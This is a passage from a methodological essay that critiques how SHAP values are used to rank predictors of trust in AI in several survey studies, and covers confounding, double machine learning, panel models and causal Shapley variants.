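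The 10.5% figure is rough. It covers all seven scores, and trust was among the three that the model predicted best, so the figure for trust alone is probably somewhat higher. In a second model, for trust in health care AI in general, the figure was 22.0%. However, both figures are squared correlations between predictions and answers (0.324² = 0.105), which don't fall when predictions are too extreme, as an overfitted model's often are. The test set also had only 165 people. If each counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the 0.324 correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.45, or from 3% to 21% of the variance.

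SHAP values add up to a respondent's prediction, not to the respondent's answer. With $y_i$ for the answer, $\phi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of predictor $j$, and $e_i$ for the model's error,

$$y_i - \bar{y} = \sum_j \phi_{ij} + e_i,$$

as long as the average prediction equals the average answer $\bar{y}$. SHAP divides up the sum and ignores $e_i$. Suppose trust has a standard deviation of 1 and the model explains 10.5% of its variance without being too extreme. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the errors one of 0.95. People whose trust is one standard deviation above average get predictions that are, on average, only 0.105 above average. That is all SHAP has to divide among 33 predictors, and the other 0.895 goes to none of them.

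A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values doesn't show this, because the ranking would be the same if every SHAP value were half as large.

Kauttonen and colleagues call personality, and people's use of and attitude to technology, the "primary drivers" of whether respondents trust health care AI and intend to use it. For new respondents, the whole model, including these three predictors, accounts for about a tenth of the differences between answers. Some of the rest is noise that no survey could predict. Kauttonen and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict weakly and point out that low figures seem to be common in web surveys. However, their ranking compares only the predictors in the questionnaire, while "primary" suggests a comparison with all the causes of trust.

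Weak prediction doesn't rule out strong causes, though. If 2% of people have had an experience that raises their trust by one standard deviation, that experience explains only about 2% of the variance (0.02 × 0.98). Giving the same experience to everyone else could still raise trust a lot.

### SHAP values for the training data

Kauttonen and colleagues computed SHAP values for all 5,146 ratings, most of which came from people in the training data. Each person gave 4.7 ratings on average, and their background answers were the same for each one. Exact age, ten personality answers and a few other details are probably enough to single out almost anyone among 1,100 people. A flexible model can therefore learn that one person's combination of answers goes with high ratings, which improves the fit to the training data but doesn't help predict ratings from new people. SHAP assigns importance to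 the answers the model used to do this.

In tree-based models, SHAP tends to assign more importance to uninformative predictors when they have many distinct values. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that SHAP assigned importance to the passenger ID, an arbitrary number, in a model of who survived the Titanic. Every passenger has a different ID, so trees can split on it almost anywhere. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes the same bias and lists several corrections.

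In the Finnish ranking, the yes-or-no questions about field of education and sector of work were negligible, while age and AI knowledge, which take many values, ranked fairly high. This bias may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because gender came fourth with only three possible answers.

The importance of personality is more doubtful. Kauttonen and colleagues describe it as having a major impact. No single trait ranked above ninth, but the SHAP values of the ten traits added up to 1.38, close to the 1.54 for four questions about technology. Mean absolute SHAP can't be negative, so when a predictor is unrelated to trust, errors in its estimated weight can only raise its mean absolute SHAP. Suppose a standardized predictor is unrelated to trust, and a linear model estimates its weight with a standard error of 0.05. The size of the estimated weight is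 then 0.04 on average, and the predictor's mean absolute SHAP is about 0.03. Ten such predictors would add up to 0.32. For strong predictors, errors that make the weight too large mostly cancel those that make it too small. Comparing the sum for ten weak predictors with the sum for four strong ones therefore favors the weak ones.

The directions of the associations are also odd. Higher trust went with describing oneself as sympathetic and warm but also as critical and quarrelsome, and as open to new experiences but also as conventional and uncreative. These pairs are near opposites, and a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce this pattern more easily than personality would.

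### The use case was assigned at random

Unlike the other 32 predictors, the use case was assigned at random. The survey software picked five of the eight use cases for each respondent, so people who rated the robot surgeon differ only by chance from people who rated the activity monitor, and their trust cannot have influenced which systems they saw. A difference in average trust between the two is therefore an effect of the system described. The same reasoning doesn't apply to liking technology, because people who like technology may differ from other people in many ways that affect trust, and trusting AI may also lead people to like technology.

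This holds only if nothing interfered with the random draw. *Public evaluations of AI-mediated healthcare* (Piispanen, Kauttonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same survey and confirms that the draw was random, and neither article mentions an exception. Men evidently rated even the menstrual cycle monitor, the most likely exception, because Kauttonen and colleagues show separate results for men and women for every use case.

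The exclusions are a bigger concern. After the survey, the researchers dropped a respondent's answers on a use case if they hardly varied or if more than 90% were extreme. If all 1,100 people had rated five systems, there would be 5,500 ratings. Of these, 354 (6%) are missing, some because people didn't finish. Someone who hates the idea of a robot surgeon might give it the lowest mark on every question and have those answers dropped.

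This could distort the results but probably not overturn them. Suppose the researchers dropped 10% of the ratings for one use case and 3% for another, and that the dropped ratings were two steps lower on the answer scale than those they kept. Restoring them would lower the two averages by 0.20 and 0.06. That difference of 0.14 is smaller than the predicted differences between use cases, which were about half a step. Publishing the number of exclusions for each use case would settle the question.

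The activity, nutrition and health monitors got the most trust. The robot surgeon and a bioelectronic monitor came next, and the nursing robot, the mental health monitor and the menstrual cycle monitor came last. Kauttonen and colleagues emphasize that people preferred noninvasive systems, but two of the five noninvasive systems are in the bottom group, below the robot surgeon. Because the systems were drawn at random, the differences in stated trust can be attributed to the system, but not to any particular feature, since the systems differ in many ways.

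Average trust in each system, with a confidence interval, estimates this predictor's effect directly and doesn't depend on how well a model fits, so SHAP isn't really needed for it.

Kauttonen and colleagues also conclude that technology attitudes and use drive trust "rather than specific use cases", because attitude ranked first and use case second. But the credit for use case depends on how much average trust differs among the eight systems, which the researchers chose. If average trust in the eight is evenly spaced over half a step, the typical distance from the overall average is 0.14. With only the two most trusted and the two least trusted systems, it would be 0.21. Use case would then get 50% more credit, although each system's effect on trust would be unchanged. A hospital can also choose which system to introduce, but has little influence over how its patients feel about technology.

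### Fifty-five students and five advisers

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) make a bolder claim from much less data in a Colombian study, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone, and had them choose one of five advisers for each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%.

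Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas trained XGBoost models to predict which students would choose AI, using the students' background and how much they said they trusted each adviser. They present SHAP results for three of the 30 situations: whether cats see better than dogs in the dark, Shakira's exact name, and how to make a chocolate cake. In all three, the models predicted that students with less trust in adults, peers and priests were more likely to choose AI. They call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people leads students to rely on AI instead.

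They describe the models' performance as strong, citing an average precision of 0.86 to 0.88. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the students who chose AI above those who didn't, and random guessing would score roughly the share of students who chose AI. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that this share was about 0.81 in each of the three situations, so 0.86 is only a little better than guessing.

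| Situation | Average precision | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.15 |
| Shakira's name | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.18 |
| Chocolate cake | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.54 ± 0.24 |

The accuracy is lower than the 81% one would get by predicting "AI" for everyone, but the models gave extra weight to the smaller group, which usually lowers accuracy. ROC-AUC allows a fairer comparison. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random student who chose AI than to a random student who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With about 45 students in one group and 10 in the other, the ROC-AUC of a guessing model has a standard error of about 0.10. The highest of the three ROC-AUCs, 0.63, is only 1.3 standard errors above 0.5, so there may be no predictive signal for SHAP to explain.

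The largest effect they found is also small. For the chocolate cake, the SHAP values of trust in adults ranged from −0.3 to 0.2. If these values are in log-odds, XGBoost's usual unit, they would move a probability of 50% to as low as 43% or as high as 55%.

A larger sample would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't fix the forced choice. Suppose trust in each of the five advisers varies independently among students, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that distrusting adults has no effect on trust in AI. Each student chooses the adviser they trust most. Among students who choose AI, trust in AI averages 1.16, the expected value of the largest of five draws. The five trust levels add up to zero on average whichever adviser is chosen, so trust in each of the other four, including adults, averages −1.16/4 = −0.29. This makes the correlation between trusting adults and choosing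 AI −0.15, only because students can choose just one adviser.

In one sense reliance is redirected here, since a student who won't ask an adult about a cake has to ask someone else. But the study's title is about trust, and the students also rated their trust in AI separately. A direct check would be whether students who rated adults lower also rated AI higher, which the paper doesn't report. If the AI rating was one of the model's predictors, as the description of the method suggests, the SHAP results are even less relevant to the claim. SHAP would tend to credit the AI rating for any effect of distrust that works by raising trust in AI, and the credit for distrust of adults would mostly reflect that students who won't ask an adult have to ask someone else.

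Another model predicted which students belonged to the group with the highest use of AI across all 30 situations. It did better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74. The forced choice affects this model too, because the researchers formed the groups from the same choices. The group is also not very distinctive, since it seems to include more than half of the students, and its members chose AI 33% of the time, compared with 28% overall.

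### 98.3% accuracy from five predictors

*Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025) reports far better predictions from far less information. A random forest predicted with 98.3% accuracy whether people would trust AI more than a human with driving, based on their familiarity with AI, age, gender, and how often and in what context they used AI. The paper ranks these predictors by the forest's own importance scores instead of SHAP, with familiarity at 32.4% and age at 30.0%.

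The 98.3% accuracy comes from a test on 120 people, two of whom the model misclassified. Of the 120, 96 did not trust AI more and 24 did, so always predicting the larger group would be 80% accurate. But the authors describe five-fold cross-validation on all 400 respondents, which would have tested everyone, so the table seems to come from a single split with 30% held out. They also promise confidence intervals and calibration measures but don't report them.

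Two mistakes in 120 is hard to believe, even for a single split. The model makes the same prediction for everyone who gives the same five answers, so people with the same age bracket, gender and habits would have to agree almost perfectly about self-driving cars.

The study's other statistics suggest an explanation. The 400 rows may be 50 distinct responses, each repeated eight times. To compare confidence in AI between groups, Alruwaili and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which counts the pairs of people, one from each group, in which the person from the first group gives the higher rating, with ties counted as half. If every response appeared eight times, every pair would appear 64 times and every tie would add 32, so U would always be a multiple of 32. The nine published values, from 6,240 to 18,816, are all multiples of 32, which would be extremely unlikely in ordinary data.

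This is an inference from published totals, and only the data, which the authors offer on request, could confirm it. If it is right, nearly everyone in the test set had an exact copy in the training set. The accuracy would then mostly measure how well the forest reproduced answers from its training data, and the importance scores would describe 50 people.

### Putting an interval on a ranking

None of these three studies gives a margin of error for its ranking, but an analyst can estimate one with a bootstrap. The analyst draws 1,100 respondents at random from the original 1,100, with replacement, retrains the model and ranks the predictors again, then repeats this perhaps 500 times. If people gave several ratings, as in the Finnish survey, all of a person's ratings have to stay together. Each draw misses about 37% of the respondents, and the analyst should compute the SHAP values on those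 people, since the draw contains duplicates. The analyst should then report how often one predictor outranks another. The order is fairly secure if technology attitude outranks use case in 490 of the 500 draws, but not if it does so in only 300.

Training also introduces randomness, because a different random seed can change how correlated predictors rank. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) therefore averages SHAP values over independently trained models and computes them on data reserved for that purpose. Changing the seed in every bootstrap draw accounts for both sampling and training randomness.

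Meaningless predictors still get some credit when SHAP values are computed on new people, because a model that has learned to use the passenger ID will use it for new passengers too. To correct for this, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance* multiplies each SHAP value by the actual outcome before averaging. On new data, a meaningless predictor's SHAP values are unrelated to the outcome, so the products average out to about zero. A simpler check is to add a column of random numbers to the survey and distrust any predictor whose importance isn't clearly higher than that column's.

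A bootstrap interval can also be centered in the wrong place. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) aims to estimate mean absolute SHAP for the true relationship between predictors and outcome, rather than for one fitted model. It shows that putting a fitted model into the formula biases the estimate unless the model improves with sample size faster than flexible models can. The absolute value makes estimation harder because it has a sharp corner at zero, where weak predictors lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the corner with a smooth curve, correct for the bias and get what they describe as the first valid confidence intervals for this measure. Their method uses marginal SHAP, which creates mixed combinations of answers, and assumes that these combinations exist in the population. Strongly correlated attitudes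 may come close to violating this assumption.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, offer an attractive alternative for models that predict weakly. Their method divides predictive performance, such as $R^2$, among the predictors and provides confidence intervals and significance tests. In the Finnish study, the shares would add up to about 0.105. A predictor with 30% of the credit would be shown as explaining about 3% of the variance, so readers could immediately see how little the model explains overall.

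Some intervals account for much less uncertainty than they seem to. *SHAP@k* (2023) describes one for software that estimates SHAP values by sampling some of the terms in Shapley's formula. Its width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of samples, so taking more of these samples can make it as narrow as you like without adding respondents.

Survey weights adjust for a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose a predictor's mean absolute SHAP is 0.4 among people aged 65 or over and 0.1 among everyone else. In the 2021 vehicle survey, where only 6% were 65 or over, the overall average would be 0.12. If their population share were 20%, it should be 0.16. The analyst should use the weights when training the model, when averaging the SHAP values, and in the background sample for marginal SHAP. The interval will usually widen, because about 60 older people would then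 carry a fifth of the weight. Weights can't represent people who never answer, and Kauttonen and colleagues note that their online panel left out Finns who don't use the internet.

The choice of model also adds uncertainty, which bootstrapping a single model does not measure. Piispanen and colleagues compared 117 regression models for each of four questions about AI and accessibility from the Finnish survey. For the four questions, 78, 25, 11 and 16 of the models predicted about as well as the best one. The researchers therefore do not treat their results as a definitive ranking of predictors, a more cautious interpretation than the one in the earlier article on the same respondents.

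Even an interval that covered all of this would be for a SHAP value, not a causal effect. In the hypothetical example where income affects both trust and people's opinion of AI laws, that opinion has no effect on trust but has a mean absolute SHAP value of 8 percentage points. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 8 points, even though the causal effect is zero.

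## A simulation with known causes: confounding, redundancy and direction

Researchers can check a SHAP ranking against the true causes in a simulation, where they choose the causes themselves, but not in a real survey on trust, where the causes are unknown. Dillon, LaRiviere and three colleagues did this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and compared SHAP values with the effects they had built in. One of the colleagues, Scott Lundberg, co-created SHAP.

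### Four predictors and their true effects

The outcome is whether a customer renews. The model has eight predictors: the discount offered, advertising aimed at the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the company and the regional economy. Two variables that affect renewal are missing from the data: how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they run into.

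The code is public, so anyone can read off the true effects. With $p$ for the probability of renewal, it sets

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.26\,\text{need} + 0.56\,\text{usage} + 0.70\,\text{economy} + 0.35\,\text{discount} - 0.0175\,\text{bugs} + 0 \times \text{advertising} + \dots$$

The remaining terms cover upgrades, sales calls, interactions and chance. Need matters far more than the other variables shown because it has a standard deviation of about 1, while usage and economy run from 0 to 1 and the discount runs from 0 to 0.5. The bugs in the equation are those the customer runs into, and reporting a bug has no effect.

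Dillon and colleagues trained XGBoost on the eight predictors. Discounts, advertising and reported bugs ranked highest by SHAP, but all three are misleading guides to action.

| Predictor | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small and positive |
| Advertising | More advertising, more renewals | None |
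| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive, much as SHAP shows |

The model is sound as a forecast. Customers who report bugs renew more often, and a finance team predicting next year's revenue should use that. Problems arise when another team uses the same model to decide how to get more renewals.

### When the confounder is missing from the data

Product need affects renewals, discounts and bug reports. The sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the code, customers with a discount 10 percentage points larger have a product need about 0.66 lower on average. The extra discount adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal, while the lower need subtracts 0.83 (1.26 × 0.66). XGBoost has no data on need, so it learns to associate larger discounts with fewer renewals.

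With reported bugs, the confounding has the opposite sign. Someone who runs into two bugs reports both if their product need is 2 and neither if it is −2. People who need the product also use it more, so they run into more bugs. A bug report is therefore mostly a sign of a keen customer, but adding bugs to the product would still lower renewals slightly, whatever the SHAP plot shows. A different value function wouldn't help, because the association is in the data and any good model would use it.

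In a trust survey, general enthusiasm for technology could play the same role as product need. Enthusiasts use AI more, encounter more of its mistakes and are probably more willing to report them. A model could then predict higher trust for people who have reported more mistakes, even if the mistakes themselves don't raise trust. Similarly to the discount, an employer might send its most reluctant staff to a reassurance session. Even if the sessions raise trust, those who attended may still trust AI less than those who never had to go.

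Suppose sessions, enthusiasm and trust are all on a standard scale. Sessions raise trust by 0.1, enthusiasm raises it by 0.6, and the two correlate at −0.5. A linear model without enthusiasm gives sessions a weight of

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.2.$$

A larger survey wouldn't correct the sign. Asking about enthusiasm helps, and both Ayoub and colleagues and Kauttonen and colleagues asked about something like it, but a survey answer is a noisy measure. If the answer correlates at 0.8 with real enthusiasm, and with sessions only through that enthusiasm, the weight of sessions becomes −0.03, so most of the bias is gone but the sign is still wrong.

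### When the confounders are in the data but the model doesn't use them

Advertising has no hidden confounder. The code sets ad spending at 90–99% of monthly usage, then adds 1 or 2 for customers with a very recent upgrade. Usage and recent upgrades both raise renewals, and both are in the data, so XGBoost could have predicted renewals without advertising. However, ad spending carries information about both causes, and XGBoost favors simple models, so it can use this one predictor for much of what would otherwise take two. This is the problem of dividing credit between correlated predictors, except that here the true causes are known, and the credit has gone to a predictor with no effect on renewals.

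A survey might ask how many newsletters about AI people receive. If companies send them to frequent users and to people who have just taken a course, the number of newsletters would reflect both usage and recent training, which are two possible causes of trust. Dillon and colleagues say that nothing about the advertising result looks odd. Most readers would be suspicious of a positive effect of bug reports, but a company might well believe that advertising works and learn that it doesn't only after paying for it.

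SHAP shows the economy's effect correctly because the economy is unrelated to the other predictors and to product need. Few attitudes are so independent of other variables. The closest equivalent in the surveys discussed so far is the use case in the Finnish study, which was drawn at random.

### Double machine learning

When researchers have measured the confounders, they can adjust for them deliberately rather than hope the model does. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning (double ML), which estimates the effect of one chosen predictor. For advertising, it works as follows.

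1. Train a model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual spending. The remainder, $\tilde a$, is the spending that the confounders don't explain.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract again to get $\tilde y$.
3. Regress the second remainder on the first. The slope is the estimated effect:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i\,\tilde y_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}.$$

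For example, a customer might have a predicted ad spending of 0.60 and a predicted renewal probability of 0.30. If the company actually spends 0.65 and the customer renews, the remainders are 0.05 and 0.70. If advertising works, customers who got more of it than expected should renew more often than expected, but in the simulation they don't. With the other seven predictors as controls, double ML gives a p-value of 0.85, so there is no evidence that advertising affects renewal, which is the right answer.

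A p-value of 0.85 doesn't prove that an effect is zero, though. In the code, once usage and upgrades are fixed, ad spending varies only by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, which leaves double ML very little variation from which to estimate the effect. If the first model were perfect, the remaining variation in ad spending would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and even with 10,000 customers the standard error of the effect would be about 0.3. Double ML could then easily miss an effect of 30 percentage points on the probability of renewal per extra unit of advertising. An imperfect first model leaves more variation, but part of it comes from usage and upgrades, which the second model then has to remove. A survey would have the same problem if other answers predicted the benefit rating almost perfectly.

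Double ML fails for discounts. It estimates a large negative effect even after controlling for the seven other predictors, because the part of the discount left after step 1 still reflects product need. An analyst can't detect this problem from the data. The SHAP software can draw a diagram of which predictors carry the same information, but discounts look fairly independent of everything measured there, which could reassure someone who didn't know how the sales staff set them.

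### Choosing what to control for

Controlling for the wrong variable can also distort the estimated effect. Sales calls raise renewals partly by increasing a customer's interactions with the company, so interactions are a mediator. XGBoost attributed most of the effect of calls to interactions, much as SHAP can attribute the effect of a ride in an automated vehicle to perceived benefit. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values matched the true effect more closely. This worked because nothing in the simulation influences who gets a call.

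When researchers can't tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to control for it. Their reason is that controlling for too little tends to produce false effects, while controlling for too much tends to hide or split real ones. This seems reasonable for customer data, but controlling is less safe in a trust survey, where many answers may be consequences of trust.

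For example, suppose people use AI more if they trust it and also if their employer requires it. Each correlates at 0.4 with use, and the requirement has no effect on trust. Among people who use AI equally often, those with a requirement will tend to trust it less, because the others use it by choice. A regression that controls for use gives the requirement a weight of

$$\frac{0 - 0.4 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.4^2} = -0.19.$$

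In this case, controlling for a variable has invented an effect.

### What to do about an unmeasured confounder

If researchers can't measure a confounder or a close proxy for it, Dillon and colleagues recommend creating or finding randomness that breaks its link with the predictor. A lottery for discounts would do this, because a customer's need for the product can't affect who wins. They also list three methods for when a full experiment is impossible, all of which could be used to study trust.

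Instrumental variables use a random nudge. For example, an employer that can't make people attend an AI course can invite a random half of the staff. Suppose 50% of those invited attend, compared with 10% of the rest, and average trust is then 0.1 points higher in the invited half. The course raises trust by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 points among people who attend because of the invitation. This assumes that the invitation affects trust only by getting people to attend, which may not hold if the invitation itself praises AI.

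Difference-in-differences uses a staggered introduction. If one department gets an AI assistant in spring and another in autumn, researchers can compare how trust changes in the two over the summer, assuming it would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both. Regression discontinuity uses a sharp cutoff. If a course is compulsory for anyone who scores below 50 on a test, people who score 49 and 51 should be much alike apart from having to take the course. None of these methods requires a measure of enthusiasm, but they all require an event that changed people's exposure to AI for reasons unrelated to their attitudes, and a single opinion survey rarely includes such an event.

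### Use and trust: three graphs, one prediction

In the retention simulation, renewal comes last, so it can't cause any of the predictors. But people in a trust survey answer everything in one sitting, and trust may have caused some of the other answers.

*Engagement Intensity as a Learner-Modeling Signal for Adaptive AI Ethics Instruction* (Oh, Talton and Bui, 2026) reports a survey of bioscience trainees at the start of a required ethics course. Among the 91 with usable answers, frequency of use correlated at 0.41 with trusting language models on complex ethical issues or nuanced scientific concepts. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose it is 0.4, and that use and trust are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At least three causal graphs are consistent with that correlation.

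| Causal graph | How the answers arise | Change in trust if use rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use → trust | trust = 0.4 × use + noise | 0.4 |
| Trust → use | use = 0.4 × trust + noise | 0 |
| Use ← enthusiasm → trust | each = 0.63 × enthusiasm + noise | 0 |

In the third graph, the correlation is 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.4. All three graphs produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so no sample is large enough to tell them apart. In each, the best prediction of trust from use is 0.4 times a person's use. The SHAP value is the same, and the mean absolute SHAP is 0.32 (0.4 × 0.80). But a campaign to get people to use AI would raise trust only under the first graph.

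Methods such as LiNGAM can sometimes recover the direction of an effect if the noise isn't normal, because assuming the wrong direction then leaves a detectable pattern in the errors. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, tested LiNGAM in simulations with five predictors and linear effects. Its estimates correlated at 1.00 with the true effects when the noise was not normal, but at only 0.39 when it was. Relying on the shape of the noise would be risky in a survey, where people round their opinions to one of five answers.

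Researchers have interpreted this association in both directions. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others, and the paper says that "frequent use increased trust". *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* instead treats trust as a predictor of how often people use AI (a coefficient of 0.58). Both surveys were conducted at a single point in time, so neither can show which interpretation is right, and both could be partly right.

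Oh and colleagues are more careful, saying that use may influence perceptions, perceptions may influence use, or both may reflect something else, such as a person's openness or the norms of their field. They also need the answer less, because they want to sort students into groups before a course starts. This is a prediction task, and frequency of use can help with it whichever explanation is right.

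### Asking the same people again

If researchers survey the same people several times, they can see which attitude tends to change first. The obvious analysis is to predict trust in the second survey from trust and use in the first, known as a cross-lagged model. But it can go wrong even when neither variable affects the other. Take the third graph, and suppose that enthusiasm never changes while the noise is new in each survey. Trust in the second survey then correlates at 0.4 with both trust and use in the first, and the model gives earlier use a weight of

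$$\frac{0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.29.$$

The same calculation gives earlier trust a weight of 0.29 for predicting later use. Trust and use therefore appear to raise each other, although both only reflect enthusiasm.

A random-intercept cross-lagged model avoids this by separating each person's usual level from temporary departures. With $\mu_t$ for the average trust in survey $t$ and $\tau_i$ for how far person $i$ usually is from that average,

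$$\text{trust}_{it} = \mu_t + \tau_i + d_{it}, \qquad d_{it} = a\,d_{i,t-1} + b\,u_{i,t-1} + e_{it},$$

where $d$ is the temporary departure in trust, $u$ is the same for use and $e$ is noise. If $b$ is positive, people who use AI more than they usually do tend to trust it more than they usually do in the next survey. A matching equation has use as the outcome. Stable enthusiasm is part of a person's usual level, so in the example above $b$ would be zero.

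Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026) used this model in *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*. They surveyed 450 undergraduates about AI teaching assistants three times, at four-week intervals. When a student's trust rose, their perception of the assistant's fairness tended to rise later. The reverse relationship was substantially weaker. A researcher might use perceived fairness to predict trust, but a high SHAP rank for fairness could mostly reflect the effect of trust on perceived fairness.

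The model doesn't remove confounders that change over time. Suppose a company releases a better version of its assistant, and people start using it more immediately but only trust it more a month later, once they notice the improvement. Use will predict later trust even if using the assistant more doesn't raise trust. Fu and colleagues accept that their design can't show what an intervention would do. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, which applies the same method to students' phone habits, cites work showing that the method can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. It also cites researchers who question whether the stable differences the method finds between people are always real.

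Spacing surveys further apart doesn't rule out confounding. In *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, early trust in generative AI predicted people's intention to keep using it about 18 months later, with a coefficient of 0.40. The later intention can't have caused the earlier trust, but enthusiasm for AI could easily last 18 months and affect both. People also drop out between surveys. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a US panel designed to test whether changes in how useful or creepy people find an AI predict their later trust. It had 1,007 people in the first of six surveys and 434 in the last. If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to leave, the later surveys would make attitudes toward AI look too favorable.

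Repeated surveys can also show that use may not have a single effect on trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Right after they first used it, trust had risen for 49% and fallen for 17%. After they had used it for a longer project, trust had risen for 39% and fallen for 37%. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, but the split suggests that what happens during use matters more than the amount of use. Interviews by Bouyzourn and Birch suggest the same. One student lost trust in ChatGPT after finding that it had cited references that didn't exist, while another gained trust after checking its answers and finding them accurate or nearly so.

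### Tests on many simulated datasets

The retention example is a single simulation, built to make a point. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP more systematically in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They first reviewed 181 papers, mainly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining predictions. They judged that 42.5% of the papers, and 16% of those in leading journals, treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists similar misreadings from published work, including the claim that a predictor with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon.

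Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each from equations they wrote, varying the number of predictors, their correlation, and the number of curves and interactions in the equations. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset, then checked whether a predictor's SHAP value moves in the same direction as the true outcome when the predictor changes. They also checked whether SHAP ranks the predictors in the same order for the model as for the true equation.

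On average SHAP did well on both. In the worst datasets, however, the correlation between the two rankings fell to about 0.5, mainly because the predictors were correlated. More accurate models did better, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good result. For one dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. One model ranked one predictor first, and another ranked the same predictor eleventh out of 20.

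Across the datasets, the more closely the rankings of the ten models agreed, the closer the SHAP ranking was to the truth (a correlation of 0.79). Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the SHAP ranking (0.09). A trust researcher could train several kinds of model and treat disagreement between their rankings as a warning sign.

But the check wouldn't catch the errors in the retention simulation. In any accurate model of those customers, bug reports would probably predict renewal, so the models would agree and all be misleading in the same way. The datasets of Wang and colleagues are an easier case than a trust survey because every effect runs directly from a predictor to the outcome, with no hidden confounder and no predictor that the outcome causes.

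Flaxman and colleagues included both complications. They generated 500 random causal systems for each of eight settings and compared the results of several methods with the true effect of changing each predictor. SHAP's correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. An ordinary correlation between each predictor and the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in every setting (0.52 to 0.64). Double ML (0.38 to 0.57) did no better than SHAP, probably because Flaxman and colleagues applied it to each predictor in turn without using the causal graph to choose the controls, so it could adjust for mediators and consequences of the outcome.

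Flaxman and colleagues' own method, FADO, is a neural network trained on simulated datasets to predict causal effects. It did much better on these tests, at 0.79 to 0.98, but the test systems resembled the ones it had trained on. It was less successful with data from a real marketing experiment, in which a retailer e-mailed a random selection of customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column to the data that was the record of visits plus some noise. Changing that column can't make anyone visit a website, yet SHAP ranked it first. FADO also gave it a large effect and missed the small effect of the e-mail. Survey questions that overlap with trust may rank high for the same reason.

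## Shapley values that use a causal graph

Survey researchers usually know something about the true causes, although they can't read them from a simulation's code as Dillon and colleagues could. For instance, they know that a person's opinion of AI doesn't change their age. Several methods add this knowledge to the Shapley calculation as a complete or partial causal graph. They are easiest to compare on the earlier example, in which a model's prediction of trust equals perceived benefit, $b$, and ignores enjoyment of technology, $e$, although $b$ and $e$ correlate at 0.8.

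### Restricting the order

The ordinary Shapley calculation averages over every order in which the predictors can be added. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which each known cause comes before its known effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it predicts while its effects are still unknown, and the effects get credit only for what they add. The method gives up the symmetry property but keeps the other three.

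If enjoyment causes perceived benefit, enjoyment must come first in the order. It gets $0.8e$, and benefit gets the remaining $b - 0.8e$. If benefit causes enjoyment, benefit must come first, and it gets all of $b$.

Asymmetric Shapley values can be used with very little causal knowledge. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight predictors, but didn't set an order within either group. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which also predict income. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which is a lot when always guessing the more common income group is already right 76% of the time.

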